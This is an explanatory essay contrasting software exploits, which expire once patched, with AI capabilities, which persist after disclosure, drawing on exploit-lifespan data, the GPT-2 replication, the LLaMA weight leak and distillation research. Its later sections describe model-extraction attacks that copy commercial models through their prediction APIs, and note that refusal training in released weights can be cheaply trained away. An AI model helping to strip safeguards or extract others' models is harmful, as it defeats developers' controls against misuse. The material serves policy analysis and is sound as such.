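# Why AI capabilities spread after disclosure while software exploits expire

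## Why disclosure ends an exploit but not an AI capability

An exploit is code or a technique that lets an outsider use a software flaw to make a computer do things its owner never allowed. Criminals use exploits to steal and extort, intelligence services and militaries use them to spy and sabotage, and some states stockpile them. The most prized are zero-days, which rely on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a correction to the program, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch.

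States and companies now hold and compete over AI capabilities as well as exploits. A capability is a kind of task that a trained model can perform, such as translating a contract or, more recently, writing exploits. It keeps working after others learn of it. Rivals may reproduce it, so that more parties have it, but the first holder loses only its lead. Agreements to limit AI capabilities therefore face different problems from agreements to limit exploits.

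### The life of an exploit

In the 2010s, writers on strategy commonly described cyber weapons as perishable. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, explained why this makes it hard for one state to threaten another with them. A government can show off a missile and still fire it later. But if it names the weakness it plans to attack in a dam's control system, the dam's operator will repair the weakness or disconnect the system, and the government can no longer carry out the threat.

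EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, is the best-known case of a secret exploit losing its value. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the flaw, built the exploit and kept both from Microsoft for several years. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools linked to the agency. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue the following month. On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to get into machines without the patch, and it infected more than 300,000 computers. Another destructive program, aimed mainly at Ukraine, used the same exploit in June. EternalBlue was therefore much less useful to the NSA from March, but the attackers who did the most visible damage got it only after that.

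More often, an attack reveals the flaw. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* disputes the belief that a cyberweapon works only once, because the victim must first notice the attack, find the flaw, take the attacker's code apart to learn how to recognize it, and then write and install a patch. Until then, the attacker can strike other targets or even the same one again, and a stealthier design extends that period. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, object to the word "fragile" for a different reason. An attacker who still controls the infrastructure around a weapon can send it new components when a patch defeats the old ones. That is a fair point about weapons as whole systems, but the attacker still needs a new exploit each time.

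Writers on the subject use "disclosure" for three different acts, and an exploit's holder pays a different price for each.

Using an exploit against a target discloses it only by accident, when someone detects the attack. Attackers can lower that risk by choosing few targets and choosing them well. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) reports a study by Bilge and Dumitras in which zero-day attacks lasted between 19 and 900 days before the public learned of the flaw, with a median of 240 days and an average of 312. Most of those attacks hit only a small number of computers.

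Once a software flaw is published, the software's maker can write a patch, and attackers who didn't know about the flaw can write exploits for it. The exploit's original owner therefore loses exclusivity immediately and loses access gradually, as systems are patched.

Declaration means telling another state about an exploit, perhaps in private. That state can then protect its own systems or inform the software's maker. Neuman and Poznansky thought a state might deliberately "burn" a zero-day by revealing it in a private message. Giving up something valuable would show resolve, and the exploit would hint at the quality of those the state had left. They warned that revealing the flaw might also expose other operations that depend on the same way in. This tactic makes sense only for a state with exploits to spare.

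Most states would rather not disclose any of the exploits they hold. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) looks for the cases where they would lose least by doing so. If two states secretly hold the same exploit, neither can count on it, and each is exposed to the other's copy. Both might then prefer a patch, which would protect their own networks and make the flaw worthless to everybody else. But states would lose a lot by declaring their full lists, so they need a way to find the overlap without revealing the rest. The proposed system uses multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. A state would learn only which of its entries match another's.

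### How long exploits last

The political scientist Max Smeets refined the idea of perishability in his article "A matter of time" (2018). He called cyberweapons transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only temporarily, and argued that how long they can do so depends on the flaw, the means of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender. He concluded that this favours great powers and that cyber programmes need to be funded differently from conventional weapons. Smeets returned to the expense in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018). A state that wants to be able to hit military targets in several possible conflicts needs a capability for each, and has to keep working on all of them to keep them effective.

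RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, provided the first public figures, drawn from a real collection, on how long exploits last. A private research group gave RAND, an American policy research organization, data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND measured an exploit's lifespan from when the group found the flaw to when an outsider found and disclosed it. It had the dates and status it needed for 127 of the exploits.

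The exploits' average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, half lasted less than 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. Many were still alive when the data ended, so RAND could not average the lifetimes directly. Instead, it fitted a curve that assumes an exploit has the same risk of dying in each year of its life, and took the mean from that. No feature of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though with so few deaths RAND might have missed a real effect.

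RAND also found that outsiders discover and disclose a median of 5.76% of a stockpile in a year. The figure depends heavily on how often the holder removes dead exploits. It was 0.87% with a 90-day interval and 40% when the whole 14 years were treated as one interval. RAND calculated the yearly rate and the average life of an exploit differently and on different subsets of the data, so neither can be derived from the other. A mean life of 6.9 years, for example, would imply a loss of about 14.5% a year, not 5.76%.

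These results don't fit well with the idea that using an exploit once destroys it. The researchers RAND interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers rewrote the surrounding code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. None believed that a customer's operation had made an exploit stop working, although they seldom learn what customers do with their purchases. The data also come from a single group, which withheld about 20 to 30 recent exploits because they were too sensitive.

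In the American debate over whether the government should keep flaws or report them, the figures helped the side that wanted to keep them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* put the logic plainly: if rediscovery is rare enough and a flaw's life long enough, a review acting in good faith would seldom vote to give up what the NSA holds. (VEP stands for Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for making that choice.)

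Yet a holder never knows which of its exploits will be among the quarter that expire early, and this uncertainty affects how it uses them. In *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay adapted from his 2022 book, Smeets describes an NSA tool called FOXACID that matches exploits to targets. It saves the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and uses less valuable ones against technically skilled victims, who are more likely to notice. Buying exploits makes these decisions harder. If the seller has other customers, a careless one may expose the flaw, so each buyer has a reason to use the exploit before it stops working.

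### What a trained model is

A language model is a very large calculation that takes a piece of text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers the calculation uses to multiply and add its inputs. Developers start with random weights, have the model predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. Once the predictions are good, they usually train the model further on particular tasks. The resulting abilities are in the weights, not written into the program line by line, so anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model.

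Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, and it accounts for much of the expense. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The finished model uses about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10¹¹, to produce one fragment of text, so training took as much arithmetic as producing some 900 billion fragments. Somebody who copies the file of weights gets the result of that training without paying for it.

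For this reason many developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to what is called a closed model. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, and the developer can refuse requests, keep records or close accounts. The developer can take the capability away from any customer, which nobody can do once other people have copies of the weights. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) therefore treats controlled access, limited control and proliferated models as separate cases when he considers how AI will affect cyber conflict.

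A capability can reach others through three channels:

- Published methods. A developer describes how it built a model, and another group with enough data, skill and computing power builds a similar one. This is replication, and the newcomer has to pay for its own training run.
- Released weights. The developer lets anyone download the model, and from then on it cannot recall the copies. A leak or a theft has much the same effect.
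- Outputs used for training. Another developer collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them, which is called distillation. Ordinary paid access may be enough, so this channel is open even when the weights stay secret.

The acts that can ruin an exploit don't damage a model. Using a model against a target may reveal what it can do, and the target may repair whatever flaw the model found, but the weights stay the same. Publishing the weights ends the developer's exclusive access without making the model perform any worse. Telling another state that the model exists gives that state nothing to patch, and may encourage it to build one now that it knows this is possible.

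An exploit depends on a flaw in somebody else's computer, which the owner can fix once the flaw is disclosed. An AI model's capability is stored in a file that its holder controls, so disclosure doesn't give anyone else a way to remove it.

### Ten exploits a year

Suppose a state finds 10 exploits a year and they last 6.9 years on average, which is RAND's mean. Its stock grows until it loses exploits as fast as it finds them. A stock of *S* exploits loses *S*/6.9 a year, so it levels off at 69. Given the uncertainty in RAND's mean, that level could be between 54 and 88. If the state bought 10 a year instead, and they lasted only 1.4 years, the average for the handful of purchased exploits in RAND's data, it would hold about 14.

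If the state stops looking for new exploits, its stock after *t* years, on the same assumption of constant risk, is 69 × e^(−*t*/6.9). That leaves about 60 exploits after one year, 33 after five and 16 after ten. A state that stops funding research will therefore slowly lose its cyber arsenal, even if it never agreed to disarm.

By contrast, if 10 more actors obtain a particular released model each year, 100 will be able to run it after ten years and 200 after twenty. If new downloads stop, the number stays the same. The equation has no term for losses because no software maker can send a patch that disables a file on another party's disk. Holders may delete their copies or lack the hardware to run them, but that depends on their own choices and circumstances. A better model may make the old one look poor, but the old one can still do everything it did before.

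Exploits written by an AI model expire just as those written by hand do, but the model can still write new ones. In this it resembles a human exploit developer, whose skill also survives a patch. RAND found that once researchers had a flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit, and they could move on to another flaw when that exploit stopped working. But few people had that skill. One expert told RAND that the top tier probably numbered about 1,500 worldwide, while another source put the figure at 3,000 for US defence contractors alone. The business was hard to expand, partly because such people were expensive. A model puts some of the same skill into a form that others can copy without having to learn it.

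The ability does depend on a supply of flaws. RAND could not tell from its low rediscovery rate whether flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or just very hard to find. If they are plentiful, patching one takes little away from the holder of such a model. If they are scarce, defenders could in principle use up the supply, and the model would find fewer flaws even though its weights had not changed.

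### Patches that arrive late

The difference between exploits and AI capabilities is a matter of degree, because a patch does nothing until somebody installs it. *Darknet and Deepnet Mining for Proactive Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence* (2016) describes an exploit, sold in a criminal marketplace, for the part of Android that displays web pages. Newer versions of Android fixed the flaw, but many owners had not upgraded, and the exploit continued to sell for a high price. Some flaws are never fixed. RAND found 13 exploits for products that their makers no longer maintained, called them "immortal", and left them out of its calculation of average life. According to Smeets's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, even well-equipped state services still rely mainly on exploits for flaws that the maker already knows about.

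Software makers often patch flaws quickly. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examined a database in which 71.3% of zero-day flaws had a patch the same day and only 1.9% waited more than 90 days. Installing patches takes longer, and attackers have become quick to use the interval. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) used 3,549 pairs of catalogued flaws and exploits to track the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first trusted exploit for it. The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The zero partly reflects whole-day counts and differences in how sources date exploits, but the fall is far too large to be an artefact. Publication still ends the private advantage of a secret exploit's original owner, but everyone else now has a short period in which many machines remain vulnerable. That period ends gradually as users install the patch.

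## Copying from published methods and released weights, 2019 to 2023

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, others may be able to build a model with the same capabilities from a published description. In 2019, OpenAI tried to slow this kind of copying for GPT-2, its text-generating model.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described a language model with 1.5 billion weights and explained why the company would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI had trained the full model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, though it often needed a few attempts. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it withheld the weights, the training code and the text collection.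 It did publish a technical paper, and it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that fewer organizations would do so at first, giving everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

The comparison with exploits came up the next day in a post on the fast.ai website, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The post set out a case for releasing the model, the side its author thought had received too little careful attention. Delaying publication of a software flaw gives the maker time to write a patch, but there was nothing in GPT-2 to patch. At best, OpenAI's delay might help people build detectors for machine-written text or learn to distrust what they read.

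OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, partner universities studied how readily people believed the model's text and how well software could detect it. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip designer Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Nobody had yet released a full-sized model to the public. Some other developers had also decided to hold back their largest models, including the makers of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The delay in public release therefore depended on other developers' restraint as well as OpenAI's secrecy.

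Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, built a 1.5-billion-weight model, which they and their colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. They took Grover's code and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its text, and several attempts to reach its researchers failed, so the students assembled their own collection. They gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed near-duplicates and very short documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets.

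Google provided about $50,000 of cloud computing for the training run. The students put the weights online before OpenAI released its own. They argued that a great many others could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for countering the text such models produce.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model in November 2019, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The last stage therefore carried little risk, and the case doesn't show how a staged release would work for a model that could do serious damage. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release to MIT Technology Review as a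 way to set a precedent where the field had none.

### What slowed GPT-3's followers

GPT-3 was much harder to replicate than GPT-2, mainly because it cost more to train. It had more than a hundred times as many weights. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it, but kept the weights. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, to find out how the ability to build such models had spread.

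DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, though it did not publish the details for another year. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was the first to succeed among those who had openly set out to replicate GPT-3. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. EleutherAI, an independent collective, had also tried but had not succeeded.

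Cottier uses "replication" only for a model of the same design that scores within 2% of the original. Most developers who followed a published method instead made small changes to it, which he calls incremental research.

He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, with a 90% confidence interval of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million. Its chips were up to six times more efficient, and by then it could use public software and what others had learned. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. For an average project of this kind, he estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Compute was therefore the main obstacle, followed by the need for skilled people.

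Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the three to seven leading laboratories had the staff and machines to replicate GPT-3, because that budget would not cover many mistakes. With $10 million, he thought a team of about four would be enough if they had two years of full-time experience on fairly large models between them. He was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group or very small company had built a model of this class by itself in the two years after GPT-3.

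Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped followers up, ahead of donated computing and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but he thought they didn't know that a model of this size would be so useful until GPT-3 was announced. He guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the discovery after about six months, with an interval of one to eighteen months. By comparison, he estimated that publishing all of a model's training settings saved a replicator only about 8% of its computing cost. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months on a smaller model and Meta by about two weeks on OPT-175B.

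That finding weakens the case for containing a capability by withholding the weights, since OpenAI had withheld them. It rests on one researcher's judgement of a few cases and about 30 interviews and email exchanges, and many of his estimates span a factor of ten. His ranking of compute above everything else looks more reliable than his exact figures, because the gap between compute and the rest is so large.

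Cottier also expected, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would publish less, and they soon did. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* describes the 98-page report that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Secrecy about methods slows followers down, but the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyze how this affects developers with different budgets. In their model, a developer who spends *i* dollars on training compute gets *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), where *a* depends on the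 quality of the training method. As chips and methods improve, the same *i* gives a higher *p* each year.

This has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Developers, including the richest, also get better performance for the same spending, which they call the performance effect.

Image recognition shows how fast access can widen. Training a program to label 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report two trends that roughly account for the drop. The number of chip operations a dollar could buy doubled every two years, a factor of four over the period. Better methods halved the number of operations needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends would have reduced a cost of $1,000 to about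 $6.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. By January 2026, he could train a model that scored slightly higher for about $73, in three hours on a single machine (figures reproduced in Willison, 2026).

If a capability costs $100 million to train at first and becomes cheaper at that rate, a company with $10 million to spend could build it after about two and a half years, and a group with $10,000 after about ten. By the time the company can build it, the leader can spend $100 million on training that would have cost $1 billion at the start, and may have a new capability. In practice, leaders have also raised their spending, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for GPT-3's training run, well below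 Cottier's figure, and up to $100 million for GPT-4's.

Leading developers lose their advantage once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program gains almost nothing and everybody else can catch up. Whether such a ceiling exists matters a good deal for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This requires the leaders to stay ahead and defence to be possible. The researchers warn that in biotechnology, even a much better model might not find a cure for something a weaker one had helped to design.

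### Can people lose the knowledge?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that dangerous knowledge can be lost and that, contrary to common belief, the atomic bomb could be uninvented. Building one takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down. If the designers retire without training successors, that skill is lost, and a state that later wanted the bomb would have to repeat much of the original invention.

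MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is how badly attempts to copy the atomic bomb went. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent, and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Part of the delay came from the effort of making plutonium in a country devastated by war. But Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a noticeably different design. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

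Training a large model takes similar skill. EleutherAI had GPT-3's published settings and still did not match it, and Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of collective experience with such models. Pilz and colleagues write that since developers stopped publishing their methods, efficiency improvements have spread mainly when employees change companies. If every leading laboratory closed and its staff took other work, a later group would probably have to rediscover a good deal of what they knew.

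The students at Brown needed much less of this knowledge because other people had already turned it into code. This made the knowledge explicit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and copy by impersonal means, such as computer files. A published training program lets a beginner repeat many of an expert's decisions without understanding them.

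The argument is much weaker for released weights. The Soviet Union still had to build the bomb after Fuchs handed over a description, but someone who receives a model's weights has the finished model and can copy it for the price of the storage. Running a model also takes far less skill than building one. Cottier estimated that a very good computer science graduate who had taken a course in the subject could set up BLOOM, a freely downloadable model similar to GPT-3, in three months. It would then write 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing.

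MacKenzie and Spinardi also report, however, that American weapons designers insisted they still needed human judgement, even with simulation programs of up to a million lines. Like a model's weights, those programs are files that can be copied and run. A model's user may also need expertise, to ask for the right thing and to notice when the answer is wrong. How much depends on the task and on the model. This need limited what amateurs could do with the models of 2023, but it shrinks as models do more of the work themselves.

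*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions. The equivalent for AI would be to disperse the teams and the large computing clusters that train new models. That might well stop progress, but it would not affect the models already on other people's disks.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta allowed only non-commercial research and decided on each application separately, but it gave approved researchers the files containing the weights. It lost control of those files on 3 March, when someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also pass pieces to each other, so there is no central server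 to shut down.

According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the leak of Meta's language model was the first time a major technology company's private model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and sent copyright complaints to sites that carried the files. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down at least one copy, but the torrents stayed up. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model from the smaller company Stability AI, had leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company first offered access to a hosted version.

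CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA matched or beat several much larger models, including GPT-3. Meta had needed 23 months and about $6 million of computing to replicate GPT-3, according to Cottier's figures. Anybody could now get a comparable model by downloading it. At two bytes per weight, the largest version is 130 gigabytes and the smallest is 14. Within weeks, researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from the smallest version.

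Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all". The public still had no official access, while any malicious actor who looked for the model could find it. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the announcement of the letter by Hawley's office, criticized the company for what appeared to be minimal vetting and safeguards. Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but one careless or determined recipient would still have been enough to cause it.

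Meta did not become more secretive afterwards. In July it released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for research and commercial use.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights and discovers a few days later that the model can do something dangerous, the developer can immediately delete the files from its own site. By then, other people will have copies, and some will have posted them on other sites or sent them to friends. The developer can ask those sites to remove the files, as Meta did, and law-abiding ones will probably agree. But it can't delete copies on private disks, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

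The copies also change. Users train a model further for their own purposes, which alters the weights, so a search for the original file will no longer find it. They may also combine the new version with other software and rename it. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but an AI model can pass through several products without its origin appearing anywhere, and replacing it can take months even for a company that wants to. The committees wrote about Chinese models and had a political case to make, but the difficulty is the same wherever a model comes from.

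Someone who runs released weights on their own machine sends the developer no requests, so the developer has no part in how the model is used. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model.

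The remaining safeguard is the developer's safety training. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, and anyone who holds the weights can train them away. AISI says this is often easy. For a leading Chinese model in 2026, the House committees put the computing cost at a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A person who downloaded a model to misuse it does not want the safer version, whereas the owner of a computer with a security flaw usually wants the patch.

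This permanence has limits. A copy is of little use without suitable hardware, and a large model needs a lot of it. Governments can forbid companies to use or sell a particular model, which would keep it out of many products, and they can restrict the export of weights that are still secret. Such measures change who uses a model openly, but they can't restore the developer's ability, before release, to refuse everyone access.

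### The case for releasing weights

Many researchers and companies think the benefits of releasing models justify the risk. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that people who worked on open models saw the senators' letter as a danger to open-source AI. In its LLaMA announcement, quoted by The Verge Today, Meta said that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that without access they could not properly study why these models work or reduce their bias and false statements. The team at Brown had made a similar case for GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was releasing the full version to help people detect the model's output.

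AISI warns about open-weight models but also lists their practical advantages. An organization can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to the model's provider. It can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for the computing. It can also rely on the model to stay the same, because no provider can alter it or switch it off, though criminals might value that permanence too.

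Some of these benefits do not require full release. Pilz and colleagues cite a proposal by Seger and colleagues for structured access, in which outside researchers examine a model under agreed conditions while the developer keeps the weights. This could allow a good deal of independent scrutiny, but users who need to keep data private from the developer, or need a guarantee that the model will still be available in ten years, would still need a copy that the developer cannot take back.

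## The first attempts to imitate ChatGPT, 2023

In early 2023, university researchers used distillation to imitate OpenAI's closed models, training their own models on the answers that OpenAI's gave. For a few months it looked as if anybody could copy ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched in November 2022, for a few hundred dollars. Distillation was much older than ChatGPT, and its inventors had meant it to shrink their own models.

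### Learning from a model's probabilities

In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil looked for a way to run ensembles with less computation. An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them, but also slower. The researchers used an ensemble to label many unlabelled examples, then trained one small model to reproduce the labels. They called this model compression.

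Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea further and called it distillation. Their teacher was a large network that sorts inputs into classes, and their student was a small one. Such a network computes a score *z*ᵢ for every class *i* and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

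*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a BMW scores of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 70%, 21% and 9%.

An ordinary training label for a picture of a BMW gives only the right answer, "car". The teacher's probabilities also show that the BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, and a student can use that information to classify pictures it has never seen. At a temperature of 1, the small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much, but raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter.

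The student then trains to minimize a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) · *T*² · *H*(*p*, *q*) + *λ* · *H*(*y*, *q*′)

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, *y* is the correct label, and *q*′ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. *H* is the cross-entropy, *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which for a given *p* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The first term therefore pulls the student toward the teacher's probabilities, and the second pulls it toward the correct label. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small *λ*. A high temperature weakens the training signal from the first term by a factor of about *T*², so they multiplied that term by *T*² to keep the two terms in balance.

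Researchers tested whether a small network could learn from a large network's probabilities, using a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors. The small network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its strong bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

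### What a paying customer can copy

Hinton's team had full access to the teacher model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied what someone could copy from a commercial service only by sending it queries. Amazon, BigML and others let users train small prediction models online, and some let those users charge other people for each query. The confidence values that the services returned with every answer made the models easy to copy.

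Logistic regression, a common type of model, computes its confidence as *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)). The customer chooses the input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, while *w* and *β* are the *d* + 1 secret numbers that make up the model. Rearranging the formula gives log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*, which is linear in *w* and *β*. A customer who sends *d* + 1 random inputs gets *d* + 1 such equations and can solve them for the secret numbers.

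The researchers trained two models on Amazon's service and two of another type on BigML's, using their own accounts. They then copied the Amazon models with 650 and 1,485 queries, and the BigML models with 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tried, and the slowest attack took 35 minutes. Without the confidence values, they could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, although this took up to 100 times as many queries.

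An attack that reconstructs a model from its answers is called model extraction. A large language model has billions of weights, and its output depends on them in such a complicated way that solving a few equations won't reveal them. People who want to copy one usually ignore its weights and train a different model to give similar answers.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A student with access to those probabilities can match them at each position in the text, as Hinton's student matched the probabilities of the ten digits. Many services used to return token probabilities but have since restricted them because the probabilities help people copy the model, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

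Without the probabilities, an outsider can still collect the teacher's text and train the student to predict it. If the teacher's answer to a question *x* consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the student minimizes

−Σₖ log *q*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

where *q* is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the question and the tokens before it. This has the same aim as matching the probabilities. If the teacher picks its token at random according to its own probabilities *p*, then the average of −log *q* over many picks is exactly *H*(*p*, *q*), the cross-entropy from before. But each pick contains much less information. If the teacher would continue a sentence with one word 70% of the time, another 21% and a third 9%, a student with the probabilities gets all three numbers at once. A student with the text sees one word, and has to work out the rest from many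 similar sentences.

A provider can hide its model's probabilities without inconveniencing most customers much, but it has to show them the text the model writes, because that is what they pay for.

### How small errors grow

Training on a teacher's text is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying recorded examples. Robotics researchers had known for years that in this kind of learning, one mistake can lead to more. For example, recordings of a good driver show a car in the middle of the road. If a machine trained on them drifts toward the edge, it is in a situation that none of its examples cover, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

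Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how many more mistakes a copier can make than the expert it imitates. Suppose that in the kinds of situations the expert gets into, the copier differs from the expert with probability *ε* at each step. Over a task of *N* steps, it will make at most *N*²*ε* more mistakes than the expert, on average. This is because the chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most *Nε*, and if it does, it can be wrong on at most *N* steps.

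With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 50 steps, the chance of leaving the path is at most 0.5, and the limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 mistakes. If errors did not compound, the copier would make 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes. For a task of 100 steps, the limit is 100 mistakes if errors compound, and the copier would make 1 mistake if they did not. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the number of independent errors but quadruples the limit for compounding ones.

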